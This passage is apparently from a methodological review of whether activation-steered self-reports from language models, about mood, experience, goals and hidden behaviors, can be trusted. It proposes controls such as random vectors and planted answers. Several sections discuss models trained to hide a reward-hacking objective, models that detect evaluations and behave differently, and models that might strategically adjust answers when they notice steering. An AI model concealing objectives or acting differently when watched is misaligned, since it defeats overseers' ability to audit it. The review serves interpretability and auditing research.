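The workshop paper's experiment does the second. It used Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with vectors for joy, anger, fear and calm. The coefficients were 2.0 for Qwen and Gemma and 1.5 for Llama, which kept the steered text coherent. In a typical case, the researchers steered a model toward joy, asked how it felt and recorded the answer, then did the same for anger. Next, they showed the unsteered model four answers produced under anger steering and asked it to predict its answer under joy steering.

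They measured the "source pull", which is the prediction's word overlap with the anger answer minus its overlap with the joy answer. A positive value means that the prediction resembles the wrong answer more closely. The averages cover 240 combinations of question and emotions:

| Examples in the prompt | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Wrong emotion, not labeled | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
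| Wrong emotion, labeled correctly | −0.002 | −0.016 | +0.010 |
| Wrong emotion, labeled as the right one | −0.010 | +0.094 | +0.041 |

The last two rows come from a version in which the model also had to name the emotion the examples belonged to, so they aren't directly comparable with the first two. In all three models, unlabeled examples of the wrong emotion pulled the predictions toward that emotion. The shifts are small. In Llama, a prediction that exactly matched the joy answer would score about −0.9, and the shift between the first two rows is about 14% of that distance.

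The experiment is less relevant to steered self-reports than the argument behind it is. The models made their predictions without steering, so there was no joy state for the predictions to reflect. The unlabeled prompt also presented the examples as previous answers and asked for the next one, so imitating them was reasonable. The results show that example answers influence these predictions, but they do not show that a steered model's report about its current state depends on the prompt as much.

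For a closer comparison, Singh and colleagues made a matched change to models' prompts instead of their activations, such as adding an instruction that they are obsessed with a certain concept. They then asked the models to choose between an injected thought and no perturbation, or among no intervention, a change to the input and a change to the activations. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' summary, models that reproduced the detection effect couldn't reliably distinguish changes to the prompt from changes to the activations. Such a model may correctly report that something is unusual but make up the claim that someone altered its activations.

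Even a true report that depends on the model's state may require no special access to it. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with no more computation. They had models reason about their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a program picks the next token, and found that models could appear to introspect under a looser definition while failing this one. If an outside reader could guess "volcanoes" just as reliably from the steered model's first forty words, the model's correct answer would show no advantage over the reader's.

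## Steered reports of experience, mood and goals

Researchers can grade a model's report about an injected concept because they chose the concept. They don't know the correct answer when they ask whether a model has experiences, and they know it at best partly when they ask about its mood or goals. Studies that steer models while asking about these topics therefore rely on indirect checks, such as accuracy on factual questions or a separate reading of the model's activations.

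### Deception latents and claims of consciousness

The first experiment in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* used no steering. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt told seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models to focus on their own focus and keep feeding output back into input, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Six of the models reported one in 96 to 100% of trials. In three control conditions (writing a history of Rome, generating ideas about consciousness, or no preparation), the models almost never did, except that Claude 4 Opus reported an experience in every trial without preparation.

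To test whether such claims were role-play, the researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B the same self-focus prompt while steering it with latents labeled as deception or role-play. They then asked whether it was subjectively conscious at that moment. They varied each of six latents from −0.6 (suppression) to +0.6 (amplification), with ten runs per setting. Suppression brought "yes" answers close to 100%, and amplification made them much rarer. In a further test, they steered two to four randomly chosen latents from this set together:

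| Measure | Latents suppressed | Latents amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness after the self-focus prompt | 96% | 16% |
| Claims after each of the three control prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful answers to TruthfulQA | 44% | 20% |
| Toxicity, from 1 to 5 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| Violence, from 1 to 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the claims were role-play, amplifying the role-play latents should have produced more of them. Berg and colleagues therefore suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies experience. Their main evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Suppressing the latents gave more truthful answers than amplifying them in 28 of the 29 categories that could be compared, so the latents seem to affect honesty in general.

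The comparison leaves out the unsteered model, at least in the October 2025 version of the paper. If unsteered Llama answered 40% of the questions truthfully, suppression made it slightly more truthful, but if it answered 60% truthfully, steering in either direction made it less truthful, and suppression had the smaller effect.

The zeros after the control prompts are also weaker evidence than they seem. Berg and colleagues take them to mean that the effect is specific to self-focus, but they ran 20 trials per control. In the first row, moving from amplification to suppression multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 126. If the chance of a "yes" after a control prompt started at 0.01%, the same multiplication would raise it to only 1.2%, and 20 trials would still produce no "yes" 78% of the time.

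They make a better case against the idea that suppression just weakens everything the model learned in post-training. With the latents suppressed, Llama's answers to prompts about violence, sex, politics and self-harm stayed at or near the bottom of the scale. But suppression could still weaken the model's training to deny experience without weakening its training against violent content, because the two may depend on different activations.

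The October 2025 version also reports no comparison with random latents and no measure of coherence. The researchers chose the range because it was reportedly the most stable for these latents, which is reasonable but doesn't replace scoring the answers. One affirmative answer reads "Yes. I am here. Now." The self-focus prompt had told the model to maintain focus on "the present state", so a short echo of the prompt could count as a claim of consciousness. McKenzie and colleagues, including two of the same authors, later scored the quality of every steered answer from this model, so the check is feasible.

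Another possible explanation is that Llama learned to associate denials of consciousness with deception from fiction in its training text, where machines that deny being conscious are often hiding something. Its denials would then activate the latents labelled as deception whether or not they were false, and suppressing those latents would make denials rarer. I think this is at least as plausible as the denials being deceptive, and the experiment doesn't distinguish the two.

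### Ratings of mood

A yes-or-no answer is crude, so some researchers ask for a number instead. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied how eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters rated their own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, the researchers asked for a rating from 0 to 9, then removed the question and answer so they wouldn't affect later turns.

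The researchers calculated each rating as an average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, because the numbers a model writes tend to cluster on a few values. Suppose a model gives 6 a probability of 30%, 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 10%. Its rating is 6.8. If the probabilities change to 15%, 50% and 35%, the rating rises to 7.2, although always picking the most likely digit would give 7 both times.

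The researchers compared these ratings with probes. A probe is a direction in activation space that researchers use to read a state instead of changing it. Its score is the sum of the products of matching entries in the activation and the direction. An earlier version of the study, based on 40 conversations and mainly on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, found correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 between ratings and probes, and concluded that the model was introspecting. The revised version comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. It reads each probe both before and after the rating question, and expresses the association as the change in rating, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation of probe score:

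| State | Probe read before the question | Probe read after the question |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Asking for a rating moved the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of the previous response moved them just as far. So the ratings mostly follow a state that the request creates. Over the ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the matching probe scores fell.

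Martorell and Bianchi then steered the models along the probes while asking for ratings. They chose coefficients for each model and state at which the text stayed well formed, and steered five layers at once. The rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state, but the details vary a great deal:

| Model and state | Coefficient | Change in rating from −α to +α | Answers starting with a digit |
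|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, wellbeing | 4 | +5.28 | 98% |
| Llama 3B, focus | 4 | +2.75 | 100% |
| Qwen 7B, wellbeing | 50 | +0.27 | 100% |
| Gemma 1B, focus | 125 | +0.90 | 48% |
| Gemma 1B, impulsivity | 250 | −4.62 | 90% |
| Gemma 4B, focus | 1,000 | −1.80 | 100% |

The last column is a simple measure of coherence for this task. It is needed because the calculation yields a rating even when the model is unlikely to answer with a digit. For focus in Gemma 1B, more than half of the steered answers did not start with a digit. When the same model was steered on impulsivity, a judge found that its ordinary responses sounded more impulsive, but its rating of its own impulsivity fell by more than half the scale.

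Random directions of the same length also changed some ratings. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the probe direction had a larger effect than any of the 20 random ones for three of the four states. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, it did so only for wellbeing, and one random direction changed the focus rating by 3.96 points. A large change in a rating is therefore poor evidence that a direction is connected to the named state unless someone has compared it with the effects of random directions in the same model.

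In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the effect of steering on the ratings depended mainly on its timing. Steering only before the question shifted the probe's reading of the preceding response by 9 to 16 times its usual standard deviation but barely changed the ratings, except for focus, which moved by 0.81 points. Steering from the question onward produced 68 to 104% of the full effect. By the probe's measure, the model had just written an extraordinarily happy response, but once the steering stopped, it rated its happiness about the same as usual. The question asks how the model is "right now", so the ratings under later steering could still reflect its present state, but the vector could equally be pushing the digits directly.

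### How far a probe can stand in for a state

A probe is limited by the examples used to build it. To build their wellbeing probe, Martorell and Bianchi recorded a model's activations while it answered neutral questions under two instructions. One told the model that it was "really, profoundly sad" and should sound sad, mostly through phrasing and cadence. The other did the same for happiness. The resulting direction separates sad writing from happy writing, and both of their validation tests also use written text. They accept that their probes may measure expressed emotion, but argue that a rating that doesn't even follow the tone of the previous response is a poor measure of mood.

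This is a fair criticism of the ratings, but a mismatch doesn't show which of the two measurements was wrong. If a model had a mood that didn't affect its tone, an accurate rating would disagree with the probe.

Agreement can mislead as well. If v is a unit vector, steering along it changes the probe score at that layer by a fixed amount:

(h + αv) · v = h · v + α

The probe score must rise with the steering strength α, whether or not the model's mood has changed. If the model's rating rises too, the two agree, but the arithmetic of steering guaranteed the rise in the score. Reading the probe after the question is also a problem, because the activation that produces the rating may already contain the number the model is about to write. According to Martorell and Bianchi, the emotion probes in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were also read only after the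 question, and their readings showed at most moderate correlations with numeric ratings.

The ratings weren't specific to one state either. A rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. The models' ratings of themselves also rose and fell with their ratings of the user, almost as much as with their ratings of "the assistant".

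Another way to check a model's report is to test whether its words match properties of its activations, as *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) does for the vocabulary models use in self-examination. ZackDadfar, describing what appears to be the same study in a forum comment, reports that when Llama 70B used the word "loop", its activations were more similar to their own earlier values, and that its use of "surge" correlated with a higher peak activation norm. Both correlations were 0.44, so each accounts for about 19% of the variation, and they disappeared when the model used the same words to describe other things.

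This has the advantage of not relying on a probe trained on emotional writing. But repetitive text can also make activations repeat, and a model that has been writing repetitively could choose the word "loop" because of that text. Lindsey's internality criterion would require ruling out this explanation.

### Questions about goals and testing

Questions about goals are a little easier to check, because researchers can train a goal or habit into a model and then ask about it. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) does this with a model that has learned to switch into French. The researchers built a direction for the behavior and steered with it while asking the model to describe its own behavior. The best configuration produced a clean report on only 8% of prompts, compared with 89% when the researchers instead used the direction during training to teach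 the model to report.

They also tracked coherence and what they call behavior leak. At high coefficients, or without a cap on the steered activation, the model started responding in French instead of describing its habit. A language detector can count these failures because a description of the habit would be in English.

This separation isn't possible for most interesting goals. Suppose a researcher steers a model with a vector for seeking power, and the model writes that it wants more control. That sentence could be a report of a goal or the steered behavior itself, since the vector encourages the model to write like someone who wants power. Claims of experience are ambiguous in the same way. The French experiment suggests that behavior can replace the report while the text is still fluent, so a coherence score wouldn't detect the replacement.

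Steering can change the style of a model's answer as well as its content. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) scored steered answers for features such as emotional tone and how often the model refers to itself. In one example, a Gemma model was asked to choose between two ways to handle a difficult math problem. Without steering, it preferred the certain option and gave a reason. With steering, it chose the other option, introduced itself as a helpful and concise assistant, and described the limits of its programming. A reader could easily take these remarks for self-disclosure, although the question was about a math problem.

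Asking a model whether it is being tested is more useful than most self-report questions because the researcher knows the answer. Martorell and Bianchi report that Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that some reasoning models seem to detect evaluations and behave differently in them, and that researchers can probe and steer the underlying state. A self-report study would need to steer the model in real tests and in ordinary conversations, because a vector that makes it say "this is a test" in both has only changed its default answer.

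A similar design could test the deception latents. *43 sae features differentiate concealment from confession in 1* studies a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. Berg and colleagues also used Llama 3.3 70B. The honesty interpretation would gain support if suppressing their latents made the trained version admit its known objective but didn't make a version without this training claim one it lacked.

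### What a smooth dose-response curve proves

A curve that rises steadily with the coefficient can seem to show a hidden answer gradually emerging. Two simple equations for the log-odds of "yes" explain why this doesn't follow. In the first, the vector changes a state s by c for each unit of α, and the answer depends on the state with weight w. In the second, the vector acts on the answer directly, as in causal bypassing:

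through the state: log-odds = b + w(s + cα)

directly: log-odds = d + mα

If d = b + ws and m = wc, the two curves are identical at every coefficient. Testing more strengths and running more trials would only give a more precise measurement of the same curve.

The smoothness comes from the conversion of log-odds into probabilities. Taking −0.5 and +0.5 as the middles of the two ranges Berg and colleagues used, their 96% and 16% fit the line

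log-odds = 0.76 − 4.84α

This line predicts "yes" in about 90% of answers at −0.3, 68% without steering and 33% at +0.3. These calculated values form a smooth curve without any assumption about experience. An average can also look smooth when no single answer changes gradually. If ten runs each switch abruptly from "no" to "yes" at different coefficients, their average rises in ten small steps.

The curve shows that the vector influences the answer over that range. Comparison with random vectors can also show that the direction matters. Separating the two routes requires a different experiment, such as changing the state without the vector or stopping the steering before the answer. In both versions of Martorell and Bianchi's study, steering moved most ratings in the expected direction. They first took this, together with a link between the ratings and probe readings from the previous turn,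 as support for introspection. In the revised version, they compared readings from before and after the question in eight models and found that the ratings hardly followed the model's state before the question.

In the earlier version, the researchers also steered the 3-billion-parameter Llama from distracted toward focused, and the wellbeing probe then explained 76% of the variation in wellbeing ratings, up from 30%. They argued that a constant push can't create such a link, since it is the same in every conversation. But a constant push can move the ratings from a flat part of an S-shaped curve to a steep one, where existing differences between conversations have more effect. The ratings did spread over a wider range as the steering coefficient grew, which fits this explanation.

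### Agreement across questions and vectors

The best argument for trusting steered reports combines many curves. Suppose five vectors, built by different methods from different texts, all lead a model to affirm experience. Suppose they do so across many wordings, including questions where affirming experience requires a "no", and also make the model more accurate on unrelated facts. Each vector has side effects, but it would be a coincidence if the side effects of all five led the model to affirm experience.

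This argument is stronger the more independent the vectors' side effects are. Suppose each vector's side effects have an even chance of pushing toward affirmation. If they are independent, all five vectors would push that way by accident 1 time in 32, so their agreement could multiply the odds of a common genuine cause by at most 32. If all five share one side effect, the chance is 1 in 2, and their agreement could multiply the odds by at most 2, the same as a single vector.

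Sharing seems likely in practice, because Berg and colleagues chose all six latents for their similar labels and used the same set in their combined runs. A chat model's denials also come largely from post-training, so any vector that disrupts the effects of that training could return the model to describing itself as human writers do. According to Martorell and Bianchi, a 2026 study by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov found that steering along a welfare direction also changes self-reports, but such a direction would obviously influence words about welfare.

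Martorell and Bianchi found that the four ratings had an average correlation of 0.23 with one another, while the four probe scores were almost uncorrelated after the question. A tendency to give high or low numbers regardless of the question may therefore explain part of the apparent agreement between the ratings.

Berg and colleagues also cite agreement between models. They asked models for five adjectives describing their current state, and the answers were more alike after the self-focus prompt than after the controls. The average similarity was 0.657, against 0.628 after the history prompt. The difference is small, and its extremely low p-value comes from treating 9,591 pairs of answers as independent observations, although all the pairs were formed from about 140 answers. Much of the vocabulary also came from the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Focused, Present, Recursive, Self-referential,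 Disciplined", and four of those five words appear in the prompt in some form.

The TruthfulQA result is the paper's most valuable corroboration because the benchmark's questions have known answers and cover subjects from law to health. Comparing it with an unsteered baseline and with steering on random latents could show that suppressing deception makes Llama more honest. But honesty would only mean that the model reports what it internally treats as true. The model can learn about health and law from a great deal of training text, but the text about experience comes from people describing their own, so an honest answer about the model's experience could still be wrong.

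## Whether a trustworthy middle range exists

Researchers can usually find the coherent range, the coefficients at which a steered model's answers stay fluent and relevant. They need more than this to learn about a model's goals or experience. They need a trustworthy range, in which a changed self-report is evidence about the model and not only about the added vector. The case for such a range rests on five premises:

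1. Some strengths change the model's answers while the text stays coherent.
2. The change is specific to the question about the model.
3. The change reflects a state of the model, not content that the vector carries.
4. Researchers can find these strengths without already knowing the right answer.
5. A range calibrated on questions with checkable answers also holds for questions without them.

The argument needs all five, and some of them hold for one model but not for another.

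### Changed answers in coherent text

The best evidence for premise 1 comes from an experiment in which the model had something to admit. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, told Llama 3.3 70B that it had made a specific mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security hole in a code review. The affected user then asked about it. One version of the prompt told the model to report truthfully, and another told it to deflect. The researchers built an honesty vector from 50 such scenarios and tested it on 112 others, with a judge model scoring honesty and coherence from 0 to 100:

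| Instruction and steering | Honesty | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Report truthfully, no steering | 93 | 95 |
| Deflect, no steering | 24 | 94 |
| Deflect, fixed coefficient | 75 | 89 |
| Deflect, steered to a target | 77 | 87 |
| Deflect, steered to a mirror image | 62 | 89 |

With a fixed steering coefficient, honesty tripled and coherence fell by only 5 points. The judge could check each answer because the prompt stated what the model had done.

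Premise 1 only requires that some setting works, so neither of two objections refutes it. The first is that researchers choose the threshold for "coherent". Herbster and colleagues accepted only settings with at least 90% of the coherence of the truthful, unsteered model, while Lederman and Mahowald kept strengths for Llama 3.1 405B even if only 5% of the answers at some layer were coherent. The second is that the range can be very narrow. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama toward compassion with a fixed coefficient, the best layer was 29, and high coefficients severely damaged the text beyond layer 30.

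### Steering toward a target

The last two rows of the table come from methods designed to protect coherence. A fixed coefficient pushes every token equally, including tokens that need no correction. Herbster and colleagues instead trained a classifier to separate honest from dishonest answers by their activations. This gives a boundary m along the honesty direction. They then measured each token's position ρ along that direction and steered the token only if it lay on the dishonest side:

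target method: new position = s, if ρ < m

mirror method: new position = ρ + 2α(m − ρ), if ρ < m

The target s is the average position of honest answers plus α standard deviations. In the mirror method, α = 1 reflects the token to the same distance on the honest side, and a larger α moves it further. Suppose the boundary is at 2 and the target at 5. This table compares both methods with a fixed push of 6, using α = 1 for the mirror method:

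| Starting position | After fixed push | After target method | After mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

All three methods treat the first token alike, but fixed steering moves the other two tokens far past the target. In the experiments, fixed steering lowered scores on MMLU and two chat benchmarks even at its best settings, and it made long conversations more repetitive. Its effect on behavior also fell sharply after small changes in layer or coefficient. The mirror method preserved the model's abilities best.

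These methods make the coherent range wider and easier to hit, but researchers can't use them to tell whether an answer is true. The name "target" is also misleading, because the best honesty setting for Llama (α = 36) put the target 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer. The researchers calculated that standard deviation from whole-answer averages, which vary less than single tokens, but the target is still far from a typical honest activation.

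In Llama, activations for neutral prompts, such as exam questions, also lay near or below the honesty boundary. The target method therefore steered ordinary text as if it were dishonest, and the model's abilities declined. The method could do the same to a truthful but neutral answer about the model itself.

### Whether the change is specific to the question

The best evidence for premise 2 comes from large models. Steering didn't make Claude answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. At layer 30, Qwen3 235B reported injected thoughts much more often than it affirmed the absurd claim about Donald Trump and a cow, so a yes-bias of that size would explain only part of its reports.

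Llama 3.1 8B is the clearest counterexample to a trustworthy middle range, because injections shifted the odds of "yes" just as much for factual questions as for the question about an injected thought. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) suggest in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that this problem may not arise in models as large as Claude.

Qwen3 235B also has a yes-bias at many layers, despite its size. At some steering strengths, it was more likely to report an injection in another model than in itself. Researchers therefore can't infer premise 2 from a model's size alone. They have to establish it separately for each model, layer and prompt, using control questions in the same format as the question about the model.

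### A worked dose curve

An invented example shows how much a control question can change the interpretation. A researcher suspects that a model has an undisclosed goal and steers it with a vector meant to make it more forthcoming. At each strength, the researcher asks the model 100 times whether it has such a goal, and 100 times, in the same format, a control question whose correct answer is no.

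| Strength | "Yes" to the goal question | "Yes" to the control question | Difference in points | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% | 2 | 99% |
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 2 | 98% |
| 2 | 30% | 22% | 8 | 93% |
| 4 | 55% | 50% | 5 | 70% |
| 8 | 40% | 38% | 2 | 15% |

At a strength of 2, 93% of the model's answers are coherent, but most of the apparent disclosure is yes-bias. The model admits to a hidden goal 15 times as often as before, a rise of 28 points, while "yes" answers to the control question rise by 22 points. At a strength of 8, only 15 answers in 100 are coherent, so at least 25 of the 40 "yes" answers must be incoherent.

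The difference peaks at 8 points, at a strength of 2. This is still weak evidence of a hidden goal, for several reasons.

Chance could explain the difference. With 100 answers to each question, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points. The researcher would need roughly 470 answers per question to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points, and more than that because the researcher picked the largest of five differences.

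A uniform yes-bias could also produce the entire 8-point difference if the two questions started with different probabilities of "yes". Between strengths 0 and 2, the log-odds of "yes" to the goal question rise by about 3. If the control question's true starting rate was 1.3%, the same rise would bring it to the observed 22%. A question with that starting rate would get no "yes" in 100 answers about a quarter of the time.

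Incoherent answers add further doubt. At a strength of 2, they make up 7 of every 100 answers, which is almost as large as the gap between the goal question and the control question. If more of them begin with "yes" for the goal question, they could account for much of that gap.

Even if the researcher rules all this out with thousands of coherent answers and probability readings, the vector may favor "yes" to questions about secrets in particular. If the texts used to build it include many confessions, it could make the model more likely to confess even when it has nothing to confess, and a model without a hidden goal would then produce the same curve.

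### A state of the model or the content of the vector

The best support for premise 3 comes from tasks where the vector is unrelated to the correct answer. Hahami and colleagues gave one such task, localization, to six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. At its best setting, every model except the smallest located the injection more often than chance.

This protection disappears when the question is about goals or experience. Researchers choose a vector for candor, consciousness or power-seeking because it is connected to the answer. The injection experiments therefore don't support premise 3 in the cases where people most want to use it.

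Even for injections, a correct "yes" may not show that the model is monitoring its internal state as such. Singh and colleagues give the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation passes a threshold. The rule would reliably detect many interventions by checking only that length.

In experiments, four open models often misidentified a concept suggested only by the prompt as an injected one, even when instructed to distinguish the two.

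Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar limit in Qwen2.5 Coder 32B. They injected a concept into its activations but told it that they had fine-tuned its weights toward the concept. The model detected the supposed fine-tuning about as well as it detected injections when they described the procedure correctly. So its "yes" depended on the injection but not on which procedure the question described. The researchers knew which part of the answer was wrong, but they wouldn't if they were asking about an undisclosed goal.

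These experiments also differ from an interview in that the researcher creates the state and then asks the model about it. In an interview, the state is supposed to have existed before the steering, and the vector is only meant to make the model more willing to report it. Success at reporting a newly injected state is therefore at best indirect evidence that a model can report one it already had.

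### Finding the range without knowing the answer

Premise 4 would be true if a measure that doesn't use the correct answers could identify the strengths at which reports are most accurate. Herbster and colleagues have a promising candidate, which uses cross-entropy to measure how improbable each steered answer was under the unsteered model. With the target and mirror methods, cross-entropy was lowest near the settings that gave the best honesty scores, although the calculation didn't use those scores.

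However, they calculated the cross-entropy with the truthful system prompt. The measure therefore shows how closely a steered answer resembles what the model would say under an instruction known to produce honest answers, and nobody knows which instruction would do that for questions about experience. With a fixed coefficient, the cross-entropy of honesty-steered answers also rose at higher strengths, so it didn't identify the best setting in that case.

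Other selection methods have the same weakness. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use a two-step rule to find the strength that most often produces the desired answer within a quality budget, and McKenzie and colleagues calibrate the strength for each latent to reach a chosen quality score. Neither method could exclude a fluent report of an "apple" that nobody injected. Control questions are more useful because they can rule out strengths with a large yes-bias, but the model's reports aren't necessarily true at a strength that passes.

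In Hahami and colleagues' experiments, accuracy depended heavily on the layer and strength of the injection. At their best settings, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters located an injection among ten sentences with 100% accuracy. Averaged over all settings tested, their accuracy was 14.4% and 16.8%, when guessing would give 10%. In another evaluation in the paper, which used five sentences, the larger model's best score was only about 88%, but the gap between best and average is large either way. A researcher who couldn't check the model's answers could easily choose a setting at which it is nearly guessing.

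A good setting for one case may also fail in the next:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Concept | Gemma 3 27B detected some concepts almost every time and others never |
| Layer | Steering Llama 3.3 70B toward compassion worked best at layer 29, but high coefficients broke the text beyond layer 30 |
| Prompt | Qwen2.5 Coder 32B told injection trials from control trials with 50% accuracy under one prompt and 84% under another |
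| Model version | Fine-tuning raised the average localization accuracy of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters from 9.6% to 60.6% |

The prompt that gave 84% accuracy was vague about the procedure. It asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient and included meaningless filler text. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that a model could answer this question from the direct effect of the concept, without recognizing that anyone had intervened. The prompt with the highest accuracy may therefore not give the best evidence of introspection.

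### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

Herbster and colleagues also provide the best evidence for premise 5. They built their honesty vector from scenarios in which the prompt stated the model's mistake, then used it on AuditBench, a benchmark of models trained to have a hidden behavior and not confess it. An investigator agent, another AI system that questions the model, could use the target or mirror method as a tool. It found the hidden behavior in roughly 80 to 90% of cases, compared with about 40% for an honesty-steering tool in the original benchmark.

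The same vector, which came from the original Llama model, still worked after fine-tuning on risky financial data had made the model less honest. The fine-tuned model's score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, rose from 46.2% to 79.4% with the target method and to 74.6% with the mirror method. Both scores are well above the 56.3% the model had before fine-tuning.

These results make it plausible that honesty steering can reveal some hidden behaviors that researchers haven't planted. To interpret a confession, though, researchers need to know both the discovery rate and how often a steered model confesses to a behavior it doesn't have.

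A skill can also fail to carry over between two checkable tasks. Hahami and colleagues trained models to locate an injection, then tested whether they could say which of two injections was stronger. In the smallest Llama, average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, although some settings reached 100%. The researchers describe this rise as generalization. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the same training raised the average only from 44.1% to 46.9%.

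Researchers can't test premise 5 directly, because any question on which they could confirm that the range still works is a checkable question. Support has to come from similarity between checkable and uncheckable questions. For goals, the similarity is reasonable, since a planted goal and a naturally acquired one should both affect what a model does. For experience, premise 5 is an assumption, because there are no models with a known answer to calibrate on. A probe can't supply that answer either, since probes are only correlational, as Martorell and Bianchi note.

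### Models trained to notice steering

Researchers who interview a steered model usually assume that it doesn't react to the steering itself. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report whether someone had added a vector and which concept it represented. They trained on 500 concepts and included trials with misleading prompts, random vectors or no injection, so that the models couldn't succeed by always answering "yes".

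Training raised Qwen 2.5 32B's detection rate on 121 new concepts from 7.9% to 95.5%, and the model named 71.2% of the concepts correctly. None of the models reported an injection on the main control trials, although a later test of Gemma 2 9B gave false positive rates of 4 to 6%. Training was less effective for some models, such as Llama 3 8B, which reached only 43.3%.

Gemma's rate of detecting steering rose abruptly with strength, from 0% at a coefficient of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2, which makes a dose-response curve harder to interpret. If a model answers questions about itself differently when it detects steering, its answers could change suddenly at the detection threshold, and a researcher could mistake that change for steering revealing a hidden answer. Rivera and Africa warn that models could strategically adjust their answers in this way, but their experiments don't show that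 any model did.

They did test whether noticing the steering helps a model resist it. They asked five of the models factual questions while steering them toward a particular wrong answer, both before and after the detection training. Averaged over six steering strengths, all five models gave that wrong answer more often after the training. The rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6% for Gemma 2 9B and from 21.2% to 34.8% for Qwen 2.5 32B.

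Part of the explanation is that the trained models stayed fluent. At a steering coefficient of 32, 55% of the original Qwen model's answers were incoherent. The trained model still wrote coherent text, but a disproportionate share of it gave the wrong answer that the vector favored. Training had widened the coherent range, but the additional coherent answers were often false, which is direct evidence against treating coherence as a sign of truth.

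The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noticing, because the fine-tuning changed the models in other ways. The trained Qwen model complied with 23% of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1%. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU fell from 73.9% to 51.1%.

The results also complicate the standard use of random vectors as a control. Trained Gemma correctly rejected random vectors 94% of the time, even though they were as long as the concept vectors it detected. If a concept vector changes a self-report and a random vector doesn't, this could be because the model detected only the concept vector. A third condition, with an irrelevant concept that the model detects equally often, would help separate the effect of detection from the effect of the concept.

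### Controls for a credible study

Each of the following controls excludes a different explanation for a changed self-report:

| Control | What it helps exclude | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The whole curve, with incoherent answers counted | A lucky choice of strength, or an effect that disappears only because the text breaks | The vector pushes the answer directly |
| Random vectors of equal norm | A general disturbance of that size | The vector's content, or the model noticing it, causes the change |
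| The same vector with its sign reversed | An effect that is the same in both directions | The favored answer is false |
| Control questions with similar starting probabilities, some with the answer yes | A yes-bias or a loss of confidence | A bias specific to the topic |
| Probability readings | Small shifts missed in sampled text, and gaps due only to different starting points | The probabilities shift for reasons unrelated to the state |
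| Models with a known planted answer, and matched models without it | The vector produces the same answer whatever the model's state | Natural goals behave differently from planted ones |

The expected result of reversing a steering vector's sign depends on the question. If a researcher asks the model whether anything was injected, it should also answer "yes" with the reversed vector, as Claude did in Lindsey's experiments. If the question is about a goal and both signs make "yes" more likely, the vector's intended meaning probably isn't the cause. Opposite effects show that the direction matters, but not which answer is true.

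Planting a known answer in a model comes closest to testing its self-report directly. In the invented example, suppose that at a strength of 2, models with a planted goal say "yes" 30% of the time and matched models without it do so 22% of the time. If the researcher starts with a 10% estimate that a new model has such a goal, one "yes" raises it to only about 13%. With rates of 75% and 25%, it would rise to 25%. Asking the same model many times would add less evidence than it seems to, because models without the goal may differ in how often they say "yes".

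The planted answer should also be in the model's weights, not in the prompt, where the model could read it. Singh and colleagues showed this problem in an earlier experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), in which models learned from examples to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers could predict some of these labels as well as the models did, using only the input text. When Singh and colleagues replaced other labels with ones unrelated to the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the most common label.

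Planted goals may be unusually easy to bring out, because narrow fine-tuning leaves strong traces in a model's activations. A method that finds them could still miss a goal that a model acquired gradually during ordinary training. Researchers can reduce this risk by planting goals in several ways, including alongside a lot of unrelated training. They can't build the same test for experience, because nobody knows how to train two matched models so that only one has an experience.
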